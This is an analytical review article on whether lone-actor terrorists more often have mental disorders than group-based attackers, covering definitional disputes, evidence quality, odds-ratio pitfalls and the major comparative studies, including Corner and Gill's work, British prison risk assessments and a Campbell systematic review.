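# Psychological profiles of lone-actor and group-based political violence

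## Who counts as a lone attacker and what is compared

Political violence is violence against people for a political, religious or ideological end. Organisations carry out most of it, but some people plan and commit attacks alone. Since the early 2000s, psychologists and criminologists have asked whether these people differ psychologically from people who attack as part of a group. They ask whether lone attackers more often have a mental disorder, whether a grievance has taken over their lives, and whether they believe in a different kind of cause.

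The question matters in practice. *Who Commits Terrorism Alone?* (Schuurman and Carthy, 2023) cites a count in which lone attackers made up 6% of terrorists in the United States up to 2015 but carried out 25% of the attacks. Part of that gap arises because a group attack adds several perpetrators to the count but only one attack. Professionals also rely on checklists to judge whether someone may turn to terrorism. *Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour* (Sarma, Carthy and Cox, 2022) notes that two popular ones, the VERA-2R and the ERG 22+, include items on mental disorder, although researchers dispute the evidence for those items.

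If organisations turn away people they regard as unstable, lone attackers will differ from group members even if mental disorder makes nobody more willing to attack. This possibility underlies an argument that if artificial intelligence let someone seize power without recruiting others, people whom no organisation would accept might try.

### Alone, in a pair, in a group

Researchers have no agreed term for lone attackers. *Affiliation Instead of Loneness* (2025), by the American research organisation CNA, lists "lone wolf", "lone offender", "freelance terrorist", "solo offender" and "unaffiliated attacker" as competing terms, whose definitions also vary. Four attacks linked to the Islamic State, the jihadist organisation that once held large parts of Syria and Iraq, illustrate the main distinctions, with roughly the same cause behind each.

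A lone actor plans and carries out a political attack alone, without direction from a group. One example is Martin Couture-Rouleau, who drove his car into two Canadian soldiers in Quebec in October 2014, killing one. A solo actor also attacks alone, but with direction or support from a group. Mohammad Daleel, who carried out a bombing alone in Ansbach, Germany, in July 2016, had been receiving instructions from a suspected Islamic State handler abroad. A dyad is two people who plan and attack together outside any larger group, like the married couple who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. A group actor takes part in an attack as a member of an organisation or a larger cell, like the nine men who attacked Paris in November 2015.

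Attackers can also be classified by whether an organisation directed or inspired them, regardless of how many took part. An organisation trains or sends directed attackers, such as the nine in Paris. Inspired attackers, such as Couture-Rouleau, act in its name on their own initiative.

Attackers' ties to groups vary by degree. CNA's *Domestic Terrorism Offender Level Database Life Histories* (2025), a study of violent extremists in the United States, scored each attacker's affiliation with groups, and the scores did not form two distinct clusters of lone and group actors. Researchers comparing the two still have to choose a cutoff, and their choice changes who is in the sample.

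In January 2015 researchers and police officials met in The Hague to agree on a definition of a lone actor for a European database. Bakker and de Roy van Zuijdewijn (2015) recorded their disagreements in *Lone-Actor Terrorism*. Some participants wanted to count only single individuals, arguing that peers play a large part in radicalisation and that someone without them must radicalise differently. Others, concerned mainly with detection, wanted to include groups of two or three, because the police care whether plotters communicate with outsiders, and a closed pair may give away as little as one person. Most participants could accept a narrow definition of a lone actor as a single ideologically motivated perpetrator with no direct support or direction. For collecting cases, though, the project adopted a wider definition so that it could gather many cases and discard some later. This definition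 included small cells and people without a clear ideology, such as school shooters who issue a statement about society. One participant warned that users of such a database might overlook this mixture and make claims about "lone wolves" that the data could not support.

A widely used dataset of "lone-actor terrorists", which the criminologist Paul Gill and colleagues published in 2014, held 119 people. Of these, Sarma and colleagues count 87 who had acted alone without links to a command structure, 21 who had acted alone with such links, and 11 who had acted in pairs. Only the 87 are lone actors on the definitions above, so more than a quarter of the sample are not. Gill's later set of 111 left out the pairs and people who had acted alone but only in a supporting role, and a further version grew to 125. If mental disorder is more common among people who act entirely alone, including the others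 will make the "lone" figure look lower than it is. Schuurman and Carthy argue for the narrow definition and exclude cells of two or three, which they say only blur the lone category. They also stress that most lone actors by this definition still have ties to a wider extremist movement, often online.

A definition can rule out mental disturbance in advance. One participant in The Hague proposed that a lone-actor terrorist should, by definition, have no clinical or mental disturbance. Authorities sometimes apply a similar rule. When a man shouting Islamist slogans attacked people with a knife at Grafing station near Munich in May 2016, killing one, German authorities ruled out terrorism because they considered him mentally disturbed. Datasets that follow such rulings will leave out some mentally disturbed attackers and so understate how common mental disturbance is among lone attackers.

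### Disorder, fixation and ideology

Discussions of lone attackers often conflate mental disorder, grievance, fixation and ideology, which can occur separately. A mental disorder is a clinical condition. A grievance is a perceived wrong, personal or political, for which the person blames someone. It becomes a fixation when preoccupation with a person or cause is so intense that work, relationships or health suffer. An ideology is a set of beliefs about how society should be.

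Mental disorder, personal grievance and ideology can be hard to separate. Man Haron Monis, who took hostages in a Sydney café in December 2014, could be included in a study of any of the three. He had declared allegiance to the Islamic State, but one expert at the inquest thought he was really acting on personal grudges, including one against a television programme whose studios were across the road. A forensic psychiatrist found antisocial, paranoid and narcissistic personality problems but no mental illness. The terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman considered Monis's psychiatric history irrelevant to whether the attack was terrorism.

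Some researchers now prefer the category "lone-actor grievance-fuelled violence", which is defined by grievance and includes both lone terrorists and people who attack over a purely private wrong. According to *The role of grievance in fatal family violence*, interest in such grievances began with studies of people who threatened, stalked and attacked public figures. Politicians have also begun to use the word "fixated" more loosely. *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs* discusses the case of a teenager who killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, England, in 2024. After the attack, the British prime minister warned of young men fixated on violence for its own sake, a fixation that need not involve a grievance or an ideology.

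Acting alone is also linked to having no clear ideology. In CNA's *The Challenge of Detecting Ideologically Unattached Terrorists* (2024), 24 individuals had no apparent ideology and another 44 had none that was publicly known, together about a fifth of the dataset. These people were less connected to other extremists than the rest of the dataset. A comparison of lone and group actors therefore probably also compares people with weaker and stronger ties to a cause.

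### How strong the evidence for a disorder is

A claim that an attacker "was mentally ill" can rest on a psychiatrist's report or on a neighbour's remark to a journalist. Sarma and colleagues sorted the research into three levels. A clinician has confirmed a diagnosed disorder. Researchers infer a suspected disorder from reported symptoms, often by matching news and court accounts against the standard diagnostic manuals. The loosest level includes any reported psychological problem. "Mental health difficulty" covers all three. Gill's 119 cases belong at the middle level, because his team accepted either a confirmed diagnosis or symptoms that fitted a manual.

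Omar Mateen killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in June 2016. His former wife called him mentally ill, but no record of treatment came to light. Whether a study counts him as mentally ill would therefore depend on whether it accepts reported problems or requires a diagnosis.

How a study defines mental disorder can have a large effect on its totals. Anton Weenink, a researcher with the Dutch police, found a diagnosed disorder in 6% of 140 Dutch jihadists who had travelled or tried to travel to Syria. In a later paper on 319 such people, he reported 28%. He attributed the rise to the later paper's coding, which no longer required a formal diagnosis. His first sample supports this explanation, because a further 20% had shown signs of undiagnosed problems, and counting them would have raised the figure to about 26%.

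Diagnoses should not be the only evidence that counts, because this would exclude attackers who never saw a clinician, and many die at the scene before anyone can examine them. Adel Kermiche, one of two men who killed a priest in Normandy in July 2016, had a documented psychiatric history largely because a court had dealt with him earlier, after he tried to reach Syria. Looser rules risk counting people who had no disorder. This error may not affect lone and group actors equally, because journalists now tend to look for a psychiatric history soon after a lone attack, and so find more evidence of one. The problem is greater with open-source data, which come from news and published court records, than with closed-source data from police, prison or clinical files.

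### Prevalence and the odds ratio

Prevalence is the share of a group that has some trait. Lifetime prevalence includes everyone who has ever had the trait, while point prevalence includes only those who have it at a given moment, so comparing one group's lifetime prevalence with another's point prevalence is misleading. When a condition began also matters, because depression that a prison doctor records may have begun in prison, in which case it cannot help explain the attack.

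Missing information also complicates prevalence estimates. Suppose a dataset has 100 attackers, the sources discuss the mental health of only 40, and 10 of those have a disorder. The prevalence is 25% among the 40 known cases but 10% among all 100. Sarma and colleagues recalculated such figures using the full sample as the base, which in effect counts attackers whose mental health the sources don't discuss as having no disorder.

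To compare two groups, researchers often report an odds ratio. The odds of a trait are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not, and the odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in the other. With invented numbers:

| | With a disorder | Without | Prevalence | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lone actors | 30 | 70 | 30% | 0.43 |
| 100 group actors | 10 | 90 | 10% | 0.11 |

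Disorder is three times as common among the lone actors, but the odds ratio is about 3.9. For the same ratio of percentages, the odds ratio rises as the trait becomes more common. It would be about 3.1 with prevalences of 3% and 1%, and 6 with prevalences of 60% and 20%. Reading that 6 as "six times as likely" would double the actual ratio of three.

Small samples add further uncertainty. Schuurman and Carthy mention one comparison of 9 lone actors with 15 group actors. With only 9 lone actors, recoding whether one of them has a trait changes its prevalence among them by 11 percentage points.

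None of these measures can identify attackers in the general population, however large the difference between one kind of attacker and another. Suppose a country has 10 million adults, 2 million of whom have had a mental disorder. Over several years, 60 adults commit political attacks, 20 of them alone and 40 in groups. Eight of the 20 lone attackers have had a disorder, compared with two of the 40 group attackers, which gives an odds ratio of almost 13. Yet only 10 of the 2 million people with a disorder have attacked anyone, or one in 200,000. Among the other 8 million, 50 have, or one in 160,000. People with a disorder are therefore slightly less likely than others to commit political violence in this country, even though disorder is much more common among its lone attackers than among its group attackers. A police force that watched everyone with a diagnosis would watch 1,999,990 people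 who attacked no one and miss 50 of the 60 attackers. Real proportions will differ from these, but political attacks are so rare that very few people with any diagnosis ever commit one.

### The search for a terrorist personality

Psychologists at first looked for the cause of terrorism in the terrorist's character. Borum (2004), in *Psychology of Terrorism*, describes an early literature that relied on psychoanalysis and on ideas such as narcissism and hostility towards parents. In the 1970s and 1980s, other writers proposed that personality disorders drove people to terrorism. Studies of offenders gave this idea little support. Sarma and colleagues list a Northern Ireland study by Lyons and Harbinson among those that failed to find the link. It drew on clinical assessments of 47 group actors, made when they faced prosecution between 1974 and 1984.

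Researchers came to hold the opposite view. The political scientist Martha Crenshaw argued in 1981 that the most conspicuous trait terrorists shared was their normality. By 1998 the psychologist Andrew Silke was criticising colleagues who accepted this in principle but still attributed pathological traits to terrorists without any diagnosis. Borum concluded that there was no terrorist personality and that mental illness was not a critical factor in explaining terrorist behaviour.

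In *Make out that the fellow is insane* (2024), Silke found that mental illness remained a popular explanation for political violence despite weak evidence. Silke made a partial exception for lone actors because, although only a minority have a recorded disorder, the proportion is higher than among group members.

That exception shows how narrow the evidence for the older consensus was. It came mostly from members of organisations such as the Provisional IRA, which fought British rule in Northern Ireland, and ETA, which fought for an independent Basque country. An armed group had accepted and kept these people, so evidence that they were psychologically ordinary is good evidence about members, but researchers could learn very little from it about people who attacked without ever having belonged to such a group.

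## The first direct comparisons: Corner and Gill, 2015 and 2016

Testing whether lone attackers differ from members of organisations requires studying both with the same procedure. Emily Corner and Paul Gill, then both at University College London, did this in *A False Dichotomy* (2014; in print 2015). They compared 119 lone-actor terrorists with a matched sample of 119 members of terrorist groups. They reported that the odds of having a mental disorder were 13.49 times higher among the lone actors. They then compared how lone actors with and without a disorder had lived and planned.

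The lone actors came from the dataset behind Gill, Horgan and Deckert's *Bombing Alone* (2014). According to The Forensic Panel, a forensic consultancy, the dataset's compilers found cases by searching crime and terrorism databases. Each person had carried out or planned lone-actor terrorism in the United States or Europe since 1990, and had either been convicted of it or died in the attempt. The sample includes plotters who never reached their targets. It also includes the 21 people with links to a command structure and the 11 who acted in pairs described in the previous section.

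Much less is known about the group members. Sarma and colleagues list their ages, sexes and case dates as unreported, so it is hard to judge how good the match was. The reported size of the group sample also varies. A later paper, *From violent lone-actor types to lone-actor grievance-fueled violence*, gives it as 448, while Sarma and colleagues and a HuffPost article give 119.

Corner and Gill built a profile of each person from news stories, scholarly articles and public records. As in the 2014 dataset, they did not require a diagnosis, so their figures are for suspected disorder. Later writers often call it "diagnosed".

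### Working the odds ratio

If 38 of the 119 lone actors and 4 of the 119 group actors had a disorder, the odds ratio would be 13.49, which matches the published figure. These counts are a reconstruction, but a fairly safe one, because no other pair of whole numbers gives that ratio if fewer than 20 group actors had a disorder.

| | With a disorder | Without | Prevalence | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
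| 119 lone actors | 38 | 81 | 31.9% | 0.4691 |
| 119 group actors | 4 | 115 | 3.4% | 0.0348 |

Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 13.49. Dividing the percentages shows that a lone actor in this study was 9.5 times as likely as a group member to have a recorded disorder. Later writers often report the odds ratio as if it were the ratio of the percentages, which overstates that ratio by about two fifths. *From violent lone-actor types to lone-actor grievance-fueled violence* describes lone actors as "13.5 times more likely" to have a history of mental illness, and so does Corner in the lecture slides *Terrorism and Psychopathology*.

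The figure is also imprecise. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true values that are reasonably compatible with the data. For an odds ratio, the usual approximation works on the logarithm, which here is 2.60. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts:

√(1/38 + 1/81 + 1/4 + 1/115) = 0.545

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, and converting back from logarithms, gives an interval from 4.6 to 39. The interval is wide mainly because only four group members had a disorder. The reciprocal of that count, 0.25, makes up 84% of the sum under the root. The interval covers only chance variation, so errors in the sources would add to the uncertainty. If the researchers had missed one group member with a disorder, the true odds ratio for these samples would be 10.7, and if they had missed four, it would be 6.5. Corner and Gill's data are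 good evidence that disorder was more common among the lone actors, but much weaker evidence of how much more common.

### From lone actors to groups

Corner, Gill and Mason (2016), in *Mental Health Disorders and the Terrorist*, compared four categories instead of two: lone actors, solo actors, dyads, and 544 group actors linked to 85 designated terrorist organisations. About 40% of the lone actors had a mental health disorder, against about 20% of the solo actors, just over 5% of the people in dyads and under 3% of the group actors. The rate fell as involvement with other people increased. Screening by organisations would produce a gradient like this, but there are other possible explanations.

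The new group sample strengthens the weakest figure in the earlier study, a rate of 4 in 119. The new rate is similar, at under 3%, and comes from a much larger sample of 544 people. But the two results aren't independent, because the same team used the same kinds of source for both. Clinical files can show much higher rates. *Psychopathology of Young Terrorist Offenders, and the Interaction With Ideology and Grievances* found psychopathology in 77% of young offenders and 69% of adults who had committed their crimes with others and had a forensic mental health report. "Psychopathology" there includes symptoms and traits that fall short of a disorder, and offenders with a report are probably not typical of the rest. Still, these figures make it doubtful that fewer than 3% of group members have a disorder, even if fewer than 3% have one that reached the public record.

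The 40% rate for lone actors is higher than the 32% implied by the 2015 study, but most of the difference disappears once the samples match. The earlier sample included 21 people with command links and 11 who acted in pairs. If the first group had a disorder at the solo actors' rate of 20%, and the second at the dyads' rate of 5%, together they would account for about 5 of the 38 cases. The other 33 would be among the 87 people who acted entirely alone, a rate of 38%. The broad definition of a lone actor had apparently hidden part of the contrast with group actors.

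The two middle categories separate acting alone from lacking an organisation. Solo actors have an organisation behind them but no partner, while dyads have a partner but no organisation, though some of their members may once have belonged to one. Dyads had a much lower rate of mental disorder than solo actors. If rates were kept down only by organisations rejecting people with disorders, dyads should have resembled lone actors. Perhaps a would-be attacker also has to be acceptable to a single partner. The dyad figure is weak evidence, however. Gill's 2014 dataset contained only 11 people who had acted in pairs, so "just over 5%" of a somewhat larger sample may mean one or two people.

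### Which disorders were more common

Corner, Gill and Mason also broke the total down by diagnosis, since "mental disorder" covers conditions with little in common. The breakdown covers 153 people, but accounts of the note differ on whether all were lone actors or some were solo actors and dyads. It is more likely that all were lone actors, because the overall rate was above 40%, which a sample that included solo actors and dyads, with rates of 20% and 5%, could not reach.

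Three disorders were substantially more common than in the general population. Schizophrenia, which can involve hallucinations, delusions and disordered thinking, was recorded in 8.5%, against roughly 1% of the population. Delusional disorder, in which a person holds fixed false beliefs without most of the other symptoms of schizophrenia, was recorded in 2%, and autism spectrum disorder, a developmental condition, in 3.3%. *Radicalisation in adolescents* gives slightly lower figures for schizophrenia and autism, and reports that all three rates were also higher than among group actors.

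Depression (7.2%), post-traumatic stress disorder (3.3%), anxiety disorders (1.3%) and sleep disorders (0.7%) were less common among lone attackers than in the general population. This makes it difficult to argue that lone attackers have higher rates of every psychological problem. But the low rates may also reflect what gets published, since a psychotic episode that ends in hospital or in court leaves more records than untreated depression.

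The percentages correspond to only 13 people with schizophrenia, 5 with autism and 3 with delusional disorder out of 153, in cases going back to 1990.

In their 2015 study, Corner and Gill also looked for links between particular diagnoses and particular behaviours. Schizophrenia and related disorders were the only group significantly associated with previous violence. Autistic lone actors more often showed obsessive tendencies and were more active online. But dividing about 38 people among several diagnoses leaves only a handful in each, and when many behaviours are tested, some associations will appear by chance. The link with previous violence also does not show that schizophrenia caused it, because people with the condition are more exposed to homelessness and drug use, which raise anyone's risk of violence.

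### Two American comparisons, and the attacker's cause

Corner's slides list two comparisons from the United States that found the contrast before Corner and Gill did. Christopher Hewitt's *Understanding Terrorism in America* (2003), which covered a range of ideologies, put mental disorder at 22% among lone terrorists and 8.1% among group members. Jeff Gruenewald, Steven Chermak and Joshua Freilich (2013) studied far-right killers and found rates of 40.4% and 7.6%.

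| Comparison | Lone actors | Group actors | Ratio of percentages | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt | 22% | 8.1% | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Gruenewald and colleagues | 40.4% | 7.6% | 5.3 | 8.2 |
| *A False Dichotomy* | 31.9% | 3.4% | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| Corner and colleagues | about 40% | under 3% | 13 or more | about 22 or more |

In all four comparisons, the rate is higher for lone actors than for group actors, but the ratios vary a great deal. Much of that variation arises because the rate for group actors is so low that a difference of a few percentage points changes the ratio severalfold. Between Hewitt's study and the 2016 note, the rate for lone actors nearly doubles, while the odds ratio grows about sevenfold.

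The comparison by Gruenewald and colleagues has the cleanest design. Using a database built from open sources, they compared 47 lone actors and 92 group actors who carried out fatal far-right attacks in the United States between 1990 and 2010. Records showed a mental disorder for 19 of the lone actors and 7 of the group actors, and the approximate 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 3.1 to 22. Both groups had killed for the same broad cause, so neither ideology nor the seriousness of the crime can explain the difference. Schuurman and Carthy point out that the two groups were also alike in criminal record, employment and rates of drug or alcohol abuse, so the lone actors were not more troubled in every respect. But the lone actors were older on average, at 35 against 27, which left more time for a disorder to appear and be recorded. The interval overlaps heavily with that of the 2015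 study, so both studies may have measured the same underlying difference.

Schuurman and Carthy question whether this study's findings about one ideology in one country apply elsewhere. Its researchers also recorded a reported history of mental illness without clearly requiring a diagnosis, so the measure again includes suspected disorder. The four comparisons should not count as separate confirmations, because Corner and Gill's two studies draw on overlapping cases, and some of Gruenewald's lone killers probably also appear in Gill's dataset, which includes American right-wing attackers from the same years.

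The rate of mental disorder among lone actors also varied with their cause. Al-Qaeda had inspired 43% of the lone actors in the 2014 dataset, and 25% of these had a disorder, compared with 52% of those with a single-issue cause, such as opposition to abortion or animal rights. Of the reconstructed total of 38 cases, about 13 were al-Qaeda-inspired attackers, which leaves 25 among the other 68 lone actors, or 37%. A sample with many single-issue attackers will therefore show a larger gap between lone and group actors than one made up mainly of jihadists. Still, the al-Qaeda-inspired attackers had a rate far above the 3.4% of the group sample, so differences in cause cannot explain the whole gap.

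A similar division appears among attackers linked to the Islamic State. Corner reports that attackers directed by the organisation were less likely to have had contact with mental health services than those it only inspired. In a preliminary count of 76 people behind attacks in the West between May 2014 and September 2016, 21 had a history of psychological instability according to media reports, defined here as psychiatric or psychological intervention or a diagnosis after the attack. None of the 21 had taken part in a directed attack, and they made up 34% of the attackers who had not been directed. Few of the cases had reached court at the time of the count, so most of the evidence came from news reports.

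### Planning with a disorder

Some terrorism researchers had assumed that a person with a mental disorder could not carry out a planned attack. Corner quotes McDonald (2013), who wrote that such people lack the discipline, self-control and stamina to last as terrorists, and Taylor (2015), who thought a disturbed person would be a liability to the cause.

The same assumption may lie behind official rulings like the one after the Grafing attack. If terrorism requires rational planning and a mental disorder makes that impossible, a psychiatric history becomes evidence that an attack was not terrorism. French authorities ruled out terrorism on such grounds in Dijon, where a driver who had spent time in psychiatric services ran down 11 pedestrians and said he was acting for the children of Palestine.

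Corner and Gill tested the assumption by comparing lone actors with and without a disorder. Those with a disorder were at least as likely to show behaviour that researchers normally treat as a sign of rational preparation. They were more likely to have stockpiled weapons, trained, sought justification for their plans, chosen their targets selectively and claimed responsibility. They also more often carried out their attacks and killed or injured people.

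The "false dichotomy" of the title is between a psychiatric history and a political motive, but neither rules out the other. Someone can have schizophrenia, want to change a government's policy and make a workable plan to attack it. Investigators therefore have to establish what the attacker wanted and ask whether symptoms influenced the decision, even if they have already found a diagnosis or a manifesto.

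Everyone in the sample had got far enough to be convicted or to die in an attempt, so people whose symptoms left them unable to organise anything would mostly be missing. The result disproves the claim that disorder and planning are incompatible, but it provides little evidence of how often a disorder stops someone who is thinking of an attack. The finding that attackers with a disorder did more of these things is less secure than the finding that they did no fewer. Reporters who investigate an attacker thoroughly are likely to find both the psychiatric history and the preparations, so the two can go together in the data simply because some cases received more coverage.

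An attacker's ability to plan also does not show whether the disorder contributed to the attack. Studies of offenders in general have found that between 4% and 18% were experiencing psychiatric symptoms at the time of the crime. Some attackers appear to belong to that minority. Esteban Santiago-Ruiz, who killed five people at Fort Lauderdale airport in Florida in January 2017, had gone to an FBI office two months earlier and said that the government was controlling his mind and making him watch Islamic State videos. He later claimed to have attacked on behalf of the Islamic State. His symptoms seem closely connected to the attack, and his commitment to the organisation looks doubtful. Other attackers with a diagnosis show no sign of such a connection.

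*Bombing Alone*, Radicalisation Research's summary of the 2014 study, reports that the lone actors in Corner and Gill's wider dataset were rarely impulsive. Other people generally knew of their extremist beliefs and in some cases may have known that they intended to attack. Many, but not all, were socially isolated, and the study found no uniform profile.

### The stresses that went with disorder

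Within the lone-actor sample, people with a mental disorder were more likely to be facing a major life change around the time of the attack and to have recently been victims of prejudice. They had also experienced more stress, both recent and long-standing. HuffPost reports that they were more likely to have had recent money problems and divorced parents.

Lone actors with a disorder were reportedly 18.07 times more likely than the others to have a spouse or partner involved in a wider extremist movement, which runs against the expectation that a disordered attacker will be a recluse. This figure is probably another odds ratio, and one this large usually means that very few people in one of the two groups had the trait, so the true figure could be much smaller. The pattern also varied by diagnosis, and people with personality disorders or autism were less likely to have such a partner.

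Stress and disorder could be linked for several reasons. Debts or discrimination can bring on symptoms or make them worse. A disorder can also cause someone to lose a job or a marriage, and so cause the stress. News coverage could again account for part of the association, because both are more likely to be reported in cases that were covered thoroughly. Because Corner and Gill compared lone actors only with one another here, their results can't show that group members had less stressful lives.

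Corner and Gill concluded that risk builds up when several of these conditions coincide in one person, and that security agencies could use the behaviours they had identified to monitor and prevent attacks. The first conclusion is plausible and fits the range of histories in their data better than an explanation based on diagnosis alone. The second has the same problem as watching everyone with a diagnosis, because almost nobody with a disorder, money trouble and a major change ahead will attack anyone. Evidence that someone has begun to plan an attack, or has told others they intend to carry one out, is far more useful to the police because it is much rarer in the population.

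## Two later checks: prison risk assessments and a review of 73 samples

Corner and Gill's figures depend on what others chose to publish. Journalists often look for a psychiatric history after a lone attack, but after a group attack they have more reason to write about the group. If mental illness is far more likely to be reported in lone cases, their comparison could show a large gap in rates of mental illness where none exists.

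Suppose that 30% of lone actors and 30% of group actors have a disorder. Published sources mention it for 90% of the lone actors who have one, but for only 10% of the group actors who do. With 100 people of each kind, the data would look like this:

| | Have a disorder | Have one on record | Odds in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lone actors | 30 | 27 | 0.37 |
| 100 group actors | 30 | 3 | 0.03 |

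The odds ratio is about 12, even though the two groups have the same actual rate of disorder. The recorded rates, 27% and 3%, are close to those that produced Corner and Gill's odds ratio of 13.49. If recording were this uneven in their data, it could account for their whole result.

How researchers treat missing records can determine whether lone actors appear more or less likely than ordinary homicide offenders to have a mental illness. Sarma and colleagues re-examined data that Liem and colleagues had gathered on 98 European lone actors (including pairs and trios) and 300 people who had committed ordinary homicides. All the lone actors had an entry for mental illness, and 36 showed some sign of it. Among the homicide offenders, 47 showed some sign of it and 202 had no entry. Counting those 202 as having no illness gives rates of 37% for the lone actors and 16% for the homicide offenders,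 with an odds ratio of 3.13. Leaving them out raises the homicide offenders' rate to 48% and lowers the odds ratio to 0.63.

Research on extremists has the same problem. In another study that the review discusses, LaFree and colleagues used open sources on 1,473 extremists in the United States and found information about the mental health of only 284. Of these, 43% had a mental illness. The rate for the whole dataset would be 8.4% if none of the others were ill and 89% if all of them were, and it is impossible to tell from the sources alone where in that range the true rate lies.

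### Using the same assessment for everyone

The objection is much weaker if someone has considered every attacker's mental health, regardless of press coverage. Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall (2024) used closed-source data of this kind in *An analysis of terrorist attack perpetrators in England and Wales*. They used specialist risk assessment reports to code details of 143 attackers convicted of extremist offences and sentenced between 1983 and 2021. The reports use the ERG 22+, the checklist that includes an item on mental disorder, so an assessor has to consider the subject even for a prisoner whose trial attracted little attention.

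*Study analyzes differences among lone, pair and group terror attackers* (2024), a summary that Nottingham Trent University supplied to the science news site Phys.org, reports mental health difficulties in 57% of lone actors, 45% of people in dyads and 10% of group actors. The numbers of people in the third column below are calculated from those percentages.

| | People | With a difficulty | Rate | Odds ratio against group actors |
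|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone actors | 44 | 25 | 57% | 11.7 |
| People in dyads | 20 | 9 | 45% | 7.3 |
| Group actors | 79 | 8 | 10% | – |

The odds ratio for lone actors is close to Corner and Gill's, although the data came from a different kind of source. The approximate 95% interval is wide, from 4.5 to 30, but even an odds ratio of 4.5 would be a substantial difference. Lone actors were 5.6 times as likely as group actors to have a difficulty on file.

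Uneven recording could have inflated the odds ratio, but it is unlikely to have produced all of it. If the two groups really had the same rate, and assessors had noticed every difficulty among the lone actors, they would have had to miss more than four in five among the group actors. Journalists could easily miss that many, but it is hard to believe that specialists working through a checklist would. Some unevenness probably remains. Courts may order psychiatric reports more readily for someone who attacked alone, and those reports then reach the assessor. Assessors also know how each prisoner attacked, and may look harder for a difficulty when they expect one.

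Kenyon and colleagues based the 57% on a broad definition that covers mental illness, personality disorder and neurodivergence (conditions such as autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder). Autism is not an illness, and a total that combines it with psychosis can't show how either relates to violence. The figure is also not comparable with the 32% and 40% that Corner and Gill's studies found for suspected disorder, so it doesn't mean that British lone attackers are more often ill than others.

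The sample contains only convicted people, so it excludes attackers who died, such as the four men who bombed London in July 2005. Leaving out the dead could bias the result in either direction. The sample also excludes attackers whom a court found unfit to stand trial or not guilty by reason of insanity. Most of these people would have been severely ill, and if more of them had acted alone, the study understates the gap.

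Some of the gap may reflect ideology, because extreme right-wing attackers more often acted alone or in pairs, while Islamist attackers more often acted in groups. Gruenewald and colleagues avoided this problem by studying only the far right, and still found an odds ratio of about 8. The gap may also partly reflect timing, because lone attacks became more prominent over the period and group attacks less so, while doctors became much more likely to recognise autism. A group actor sentenced in the 1980s may have had a condition that nobody at the time would have identified. Age and sex are less of a concern, because over 90% of both lone and group actors were men, and average age at sentencing was under 30 in every category.

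Assessors see people after their arrest, so a mental health difficulty in the file may have begun in prison. The review by Sarma and colleagues eases this concern somewhat. In nine samples with information from before people became involved in terrorism or were detected, 27.8% already had a mental health difficulty, slightly more than the 25.5% across the review's main set of lifetime studies. Prison would in any case affect group actors as well as lone actors.

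The result for dyads is more surprising. Corner, Gill and Mason had put the rate for dyads at just over 5%, much closer to the rate for group actors than to that for lone actors. Here it is 45%, or nine of 20 people, and the difference between dyads and lone actors could easily be chance. The sample is small, and partners may resemble each other, so they provide even less evidence than 20 unconnected people would. Still, nine people with a difficulty are harder to dismiss than the one or two who may account for the earlier figure. The result is roughly what one would expect if a high rate goes with having no organisation rather than with having no companion.

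It also makes the decision to count dyads as lone actors matter less. Adding the 20 people in dyads to the 44 lone actors would lower the rate in the British data only from 57% to 53%. The same decision would matter much more with Corner, Gill and Mason's rates.

Kenyon and colleagues found no difference between the three categories in professionals' average risk ratings, even though the assessors had recorded far more difficulties among lone actors. A mental health difficulty can be relevant to a prisoner's care without making that prisoner a greater threat than one who has none.

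### Which plots went ahead

Lone actors in the British figures completed their plans less often than people who worked with others, although CNA reports that researchers generally consider lone actors harder to catch because they have no accomplices for the police to watch or persuade to talk. *Study analyzes differences among lone, pair and group terror attackers* reports that 30% of lone actors completed their plan, compared with 40% of people in dyads and 41% of group actors. The police and security services stopped most plots in all three categories.

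One possible reason is that lone attackers were more likely to signal their intentions online. But the gap of 11 percentage points between lone and group actors is small for samples of this size. The approximate 95% interval runs from 28 points in favour of group actors to 6 points in favour of lone actors, so the data are compatible with no difference.

The percentages are also of people, not attacks. A completed attack by eight people adds eight to the group total, so a few large cells could shift the group figure considerably. All three completion rates are probably too low, because the sample leaves out attackers who died, most of whom had presumably carried out their attack. The sample doesn't show which rate is furthest off. It is reasonable to conclude that acting alone gave these attackers no obvious advantage, but not that it made them less likely to succeed.

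A low completion rate among lone actors is compatible with Corner and Gill's finding that lone actors with a disorder carried out their attacks more often than those without, because that finding compares lone actors only with one another. Lone actors as a whole could still carry out their attacks less often than group actors.

### Fourteen lone-actor samples against 23 others

One country's prisoners may be unusual, so a wider review is a useful comparison. Sarma and colleagues reviewed the literature for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes systematic reviews of social research, and identified 56 papers reporting on 73 samples with 13,648 people. Their review covered research up to the end of 2021, so it does not include the British study.

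Many datasets shared cases, so the reviewers left out overlapping ones to avoid counting the same attackers more than once. That left 37 of the 73 samples, with 5,082 people, for this comparison. Where a study reported several measures of mental health, the reviewers used the broadest, so the pooled figures are for any mental health difficulty over a lifetime.

The pooled rate was 36.1% in the 14 lone-actor samples (95% interval 29.1% to 43.7%) and 20.5% in the 23 other samples (15.0% to 27.5%). A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.002). It is in the same direction as the difference in the direct comparisons, but much smaller. The odds are 0.56 for lone actors and 0.26 for the others, an odds ratio of about 2.2.

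The rates behind these averages vary widely between samples. I², a common measure of this heterogeneity, estimates how much of the variation reflects real differences rather than chance. It was 79% for the lone-actor samples and 94% for the others. The review's estimates of the spread imply that the rate could plausibly fall between about 16% and 62% in a new lone-actor sample, and between about 4% and 60% in a new sample of another kind. These ranges largely overlap, so knowing only that a study's subjects acted alone is a poor basis for predicting its result.

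The odds ratio is much lower than 12 or 13 partly because some of the 23 "other" samples include lone actors, such as a set of prisoners in Baghdad, some of whom had acted alone. Including lone actors in the comparison group will tend to raise the rate in that group and shrink the gap. Some of the lone-actor samples are mixed too. The FBI's sample, for instance, included people who had received help with planning or carrying out their attacks.

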